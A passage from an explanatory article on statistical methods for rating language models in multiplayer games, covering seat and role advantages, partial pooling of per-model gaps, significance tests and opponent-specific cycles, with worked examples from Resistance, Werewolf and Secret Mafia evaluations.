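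The evidence that each model has its own seat advantage is weaker for Werewolf. The gaps have a standard deviation of 135 points, not far above the 95 expected from noise, and their rank correlation with the self-play results is about 0.54. A single offset could be a tolerable approximation for Werewolf in this pool, but not for Resistance.

The published uncertainty intervals are probably too narrow to rely on for such questions. The bootstrap resamples comparisons between individual players, but a game with two spies and three opponents produces six comparisons with the same result. Treating those six as independent would make the intervals too narrow by a factor of about 2.4.

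Models seem to differ much less in how seating order affects them than in how role does. He et al. also rated each model separately in early and late seats across all 18 competitive games, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.93. Based on the reliability they report, rankings from two random halves of the data would correlate about as strongly.

### Smaller samples and messier games

The first-move effects that Yuan and colleagues found in strategy games are less certain than they would be with the same number of independent rounds. The models could revise their strategies after each round, and the study tracks their results over series of five, so rounds in the same series are likely to have similar results.

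ChatGPT-4o did 21.7 percentage points worse moving first, which is about four standard errors from zero if all the rounds were independent. If the five rounds in a series always came out the same way, the standard error would be about 12 points, putting the difference less than two standard errors from zero. The study gives no confidence intervals. Resampling whole series would show which case is closer to the truth.

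*MINDGAMES* measures a role advantage as an agent's win rate in one role minus its average win rate over all roles. In Codenames, a word game between two teams of two, these advantages were centred on zero. In Secret Mafia, agents generally won more often than their own average when playing as mafia and less often when playing as villagers, doctors or detectives.

An advantage that all agents share needs only one offset per role, so this result doesn't show that the gap differs between agents. Comparing each agent's gap could show that, but the final stage required only 50 Secret Mafia games from each agent. Two of the six players are mafia, so an agent would play that role in about 17 of 50 games. A win rate from 17 games has a standard error of 12 percentage points, so much of the variation between agents could be noise.

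Rule violations also affected the results. Half of the 882 Secret Mafia games in the final stage contained at least one error, such as an invalid move. For the top agents, games that ended early because of an error lasted fewer than three turns on average, instead of the usual 8 to 12. An agent's win rate in a role therefore depends partly on how often other players broke the rules, which has little to do with its skill in that role.

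### How one Werewolf rating combines the roles

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues have far more data, with 31,472 Werewolf games among eight models. Their rating uses each model's win rate in each role to set up an imaginary three-player game. One player picks a role, and the other two each pick a model.

Suppose the two chosen models win 60% and 50% of their games in the chosen role, the Seer. The player who picked the better model gains 10 points and the other loses 10. The player who picked the role also gains 10, because that player's score is the size of the difference, whichever model is ahead. This rewards choosing roles in which the models' win rates differ widely. If the same two models won 55% and 54% as the Doctor, picking the Doctor would gain only 1 point.

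The next step is to find a correlated equilibrium. This is a set of probabilities for the possible combinations of a role and two models, such that no player would gain by departing from the choice it receives. A game can have many such equilibria, and Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues use the one that spreads the probability most evenly, so that the rating doesn't depend on a single role. They also give less weight to noisy differences by considering how likely one model's true win rate is to be higher than the other's. A model's rating is its average lead over opponents and roles drawn from the equilibrium.

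The rating can then be split into contributions from each role. GPT-5 mini's contributions were negative in every role, which points to general weakness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning had a narrower weakness in the Seer role, possibly because they struggled to share what they knew without attracting suspicion.

If all models appeared equally often, each played the Seer about 3,900 times. A win rate from that many games has a standard error of 0.8 percentage points, so noise wouldn't explain a weakness of several points. But the published error bars cover only the total ratings, so the smaller role contributions are hard to judge.

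These contributions aren't log-odds and can't replace seat offsets, but they help identify models that aren't exchangeable. They may also be a reason to doubt that the rules are equally fair for every model. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues changed several rules, including one that let the Doctor protect itself, until the village side's win rate in Gemini 3 Pro Preview's self-play fell from 73.4% to 56.7%. The new rules could be more balanced or less balanced for another model.

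### When models join or leave the pool

With a balanced schedule, a pool's offset is roughly the average of its members' seat gaps, so it can change when a model joins or leaves, even if no other model changes.

The average gap of 113 points in Resistance would fall to 76 without Qwen2.5-3B and rise to 150 without GPT-5-mini, even though both averages would include the same eight other models. For a model that played the spies in 80% of its games, using an offset of 150 instead of 76 would lower its rating relative to its opponents by about 44 points.

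Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues list model turnover as an open problem for their platform. Turnover can also affect their Werewolf rating, because a new model can change which roles best distinguish the models in the pool.

One remedy is to test every new agent against the same opponents. *MINDGAMES* uses a set of earlier competition entries, whose ratings stay frozen while a new agent plays them. The opponents' average seat advantage then stays constant, so agents tested at different times face the same conditions. The new agent still has its own seat advantage, and the schedule has too few games to measure it well. An agent plays 32 of the 96 Secret Mafia games as mafia but only 16 as the doctor and 16 as the detective. A win rate from 16 games has a standard error of about 12 percentage points.

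Evaluators who can't keep the pool fixed should at least publish the list of models used to estimate each offset. When the list changes, they can refit the ratings to the old games with the new offset to see how much of a rating change comes from the correction alone.

### Checking whether one offset is enough

The easiest check is a table of residuals for each model in each seat, where a residual is the actual wins minus the wins the single-offset fit predicts. Suppose the fit predicts that a model will win 105 of 200 games from the first seat and 95 of 200 from the second, but it actually wins 120 and 80. The residuals are +15 and −15, which add up to zero because the fit always matches the model's total wins.

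The two residuals differ by 30 wins, while chance would typically produce a difference of about 10. The model's estimated gap is its log-odds in the first seat minus its log-odds in the second, minus its opponents' average gap. Win rates of 60% and 40% differ by 0.81 in log-odds, so if the opponents' average gap is 0.1, this model's gap is about 0.7.

In a large pool, a few models will have large residuals by chance, so the next step is a likelihood-ratio test of all the gaps together. The evaluator fits the single-offset model and the two-strength model to the same games, then doubles the difference between their log-likelihoods. With ten models, the two-strength fit has nine extra parameters, and the result should exceed 16.9 only 5% of the time if all the gaps are equal. A rough equivalent based on the spread of the role gaps in He and colleagues' tournament gives about 42 for Resistance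 and 18 for Werewolf.

That threshold assumes independent games. If games share a deal or belong to a series, the evaluator should estimate the noise by resampling whole deals or series.

A very large dataset can reveal differences in seat advantage between models that are too small to matter, so the evaluator should test whether estimating a separate advantage for each model improves predictions. The evaluator can fit one statistical model with a shared advantage and another with separate advantages to most of the games, then compare how well they predict the rest. Both games of a swapped pair should stay in the same part of the split, or information about the deal will leak into the test. If the offset will later be used for models that have never played each other, the evaluator should hold out all the games from some pairings instead of single games.

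Glickman notes that stronger players may make better use of the first move, so the same comparisons are worth repeating for strong and weak models, and for close and lopsided pairings. If the offset changes with strength, giving each model its own gap may correct for this within the current pool, but the evaluator still won't know what gap to expect from a new, stronger model.

The checks should treat every new version of a model as a new contestant, even if only its prompts or supporting software changed. He et al. had GPT-5-mini write its own strategy guide for the game Resistance from the rules alone. The guide told the spies to sabotage every mission that included both of them, which exposed them both. When the model used the guide against a copy without it, its win rate as the spies fell from 33% to 2%, while its win rate as the other side stayed at 67%.

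Changes to an agent can also improve it much more in one role than in another. *MINDGAMES* describes a team that raised its agent's win rate as a villager from 16% to 60%, a gain of about 360 Elo points, while its win rate as mafia stayed between 88% and 96%. An offset estimated before the change would be badly wrong afterwards.

The format of the game affects seat advantage too. When He and colleagues removed the discussion phase from Werewolf, the werewolves' win rate rose from 56% to 73%. Models could also adapt to a new rule over time, as Go players may have adapted to komi.

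### Shrinking uncertain gaps towards the average

If the checks find different gaps, using each model's own estimate may seem like the obvious solution. With few games, however, these estimates can be worse than the single offset. Partial pooling is a compromise that moves each estimate towards the pool's average, with the noisiest estimates moving furthest:

adjusted gap = pool average + w × (model's own estimate − pool average)

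w = τ² ÷ (τ² + s²)

Here τ (tau) is the standard deviation of the true gaps across models, and s is the standard error of this model's estimate. If the model has played very few games, s is large, w is close to 0, and the model gets roughly the pool's average. With many games, w approaches 1 and the model keeps its own estimate.

Suppose the average gap is 0.1, τ is 0.3, and the gap estimated from a model's own results is 0.7. The table shows the adjusted gap for different numbers of games, assuming the model's opponents are about equally strong and it plays each seat equally often.

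| Games played | Standard error of the model's gap | Weight on its own estimate | Adjusted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.63 | 18% | 0.21 |
| 400 | 0.20 | 69% | 0.52 |
| 4,000 | 0.06 | 96% | 0.67 |

Using the pool's average offset for every model causes a typical error of τ, and using each model's own estimate causes a typical error of s. The single offset is therefore the better of these two simple choices when τ is smaller than s. For evenly matched games, s² is about 16 divided by the number of games, so a model's own estimate becomes better after about 180 games if τ is 0.3, and after about 1,600 if τ is 0.1.

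τ can be estimated by subtracting the noise variance from the variance of the observed gaps. For Resistance, the observed gaps have a standard deviation of 206 Elo points and the noise has a standard deviation of 95, which leaves a true standard deviation of about 183 and makes w 0.79. Qwen2.5-3B's gap shrinks from 447 to about 376, and GPT-5-mini's moves from −220 to about −150. In Werewolf, w is only about 0.5. These adjustments are approximate, partly because the published ratings already include a penalty that pulls all ratings towards the same value. That penalty moves a model's gap towards zero, whereas partial pooling moves it towards the pool's average.

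Gaps can also vary by group. *A Bayesian analysis of home advantage in professional squash* (2025) uses a hierarchical model, the usual framework for partial pooling. One version has an overall home advantage for all players plus extra terms for Egypt, England and the United States. An evaluator could similarly add a term for each family of language models, which would help if models from the same developer tend to have similar gaps.

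Some datasets are too sparse to support a separate advantage for each competitor. *Retrodictive Modelling of Modern Rugby Union* (2021) considers a separate home advantage for each team in the Daily Mail Trophy, a school rugby competition, but uses a single one for all teams because they play too few of the possible fixtures to justify an extra parameter each.

Choosing a single offset for this reason doesn't mean that the gaps are equal. Butler and Whelan warn that a single home advantage may fit only because there is too little data to show that teams differ. If ten models play 40 games each and their gaps have a standard deviation of 0.3, the likelihood-ratio test will usually miss the differences.

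Estimates of separate strengths are also more likely to be infinite. A model that wins all its games from the first seat has no finite first-seat estimate, even if it often loses from the second. Butler and Whelan check for this by treating the two versions of each team as separate contestants and applying the ordinary model's test. Partial pooling avoids infinite gaps, but the result depends heavily on the pool's average.

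### When the result depends on the opponent

A fit with two strengths per model, one for each seat, still treats a model's strength in a given seat as the same against every opponent. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each at odds of 2 to 1 from either seat. If all three pairs play equally often, both the single-offset fit and the two-strength fit rate the models as equal and predict 50% for every match. Swapping seats doesn't help, because each model beats the same opponent from both seats.

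Language models do seem to play unusually well or badly against particular opponents. In the poker matches run by Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues, GPT-5 mini finished last by a wide margin and lost heavily to seven of its nine opponents, but it won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro Preview. The seats can't explain this, because the models replayed every deal with the seats exchanged. If a match was one session of 100 hands, the two played 200 matches, and 65% is about four standard errors above an even score.

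Small samples can also produce cycles by chance. The full set of 31,472 Werewolf games has no cycles among the eight models, but random samples of 1,000 of those games contain about two on average. An evaluator who finds a cycle should resample the games to see how often it disappears.

He and colleagues looked for opponent effects by comparing each model's actual and predicted win rates against stronger, similar and weaker opponents. The two rates differed by at most two percentage points in 21 of 25 cases. This is reassuring for the overall ratings, but the comparison combines all roles across 18 games, so a strong effect in one game could easily cancel out.

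If a cycle is real, it needs a different kind of model. *Modelling Competitive Sports* (2017) describes an extension of Bradley–Terry that gives each contestant two numbers, u and v:

log-odds that i beats j = uᵢvⱼ − vᵢuⱼ

If v is 1 for every contestant, the log-odds uᵢvⱼ − vᵢuⱼ become uᵢ − uⱼ, the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. Other values can describe a cycle. If (u, v) is (1, 0) for A, (−0.5, 0.87) for B and (−0.5, −0.87) for C, the log-odds that A beats B are 1 × 0.87 − 0 × (−0.5) = 0.87, a win rate of about 70%. B beats C and C beats A at the same rate. The model can also include an ordinary strength for each contestant and a constant seat offset, but estimating the extra numbers takes more data.

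An opponent can affect the seat advantage too. For example, a model might have a good answer to one particular opponent's favourite opening, which would help it only when that opponent moves first. With four models, there is a simple check:

offset(A, B) + offset(C, D) = offset(A, C) + offset(B, D)

If each pair's offset is the mean of its two models' seat gaps, then splitting four models into two pairs gives offsets that add up to half the sum of the four gaps, however the models are paired. If the totals from two different pairings differ by more than chance would explain, at least one pair has a seat effect of its own. Neither a single offset for all models nor a separate gap for each model will correct that pair's results properly, so the evaluator needs games between those two models with the seats swapped.

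### What swapping seats still provides

Swapping seats still gives a correct comparison of two models' average strengths when their gaps differ, as with A and B. But there is more than one way to average over seats. Butler and Whelan rank teams by the share of games each would win if it played every other team once at home and once away. This ranking matches the ranking by strength when a single offset applies to every team, but the two can differ when each team has its own gap.

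Suppose all opponents have a strength of 0 in both seats. Model S has a strength of 2.2 in the first seat and −1.8 in the second, for an average of 0.2. It wins 90.0% of its games from the first seat and 14.2% from the second, or 52.1% overall. Model T has a strength of 0.15 in both seats and wins 53.7%. S has the higher average strength, but T wins more games. Evaluators should therefore state whether they average strengths or win rates. Averaging win rates is the natural choice for predicting results in a tournament with balanced seats.

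As with models X and Y earlier, either average can hide a difference that matters in practice. A wins 47.7% of its games against B when each takes the first seat in half of them, but A's first-seat strength is 0.4 higher than B's.

Evaluators should publish the win rate from each seat alongside the average, much as *MINDGAMES* recommends for roles. This takes no extra matches, but each rate comes from only half the games. In a 40-game match, each rate has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so even a 20-point difference between the seats could easily be due to chance.
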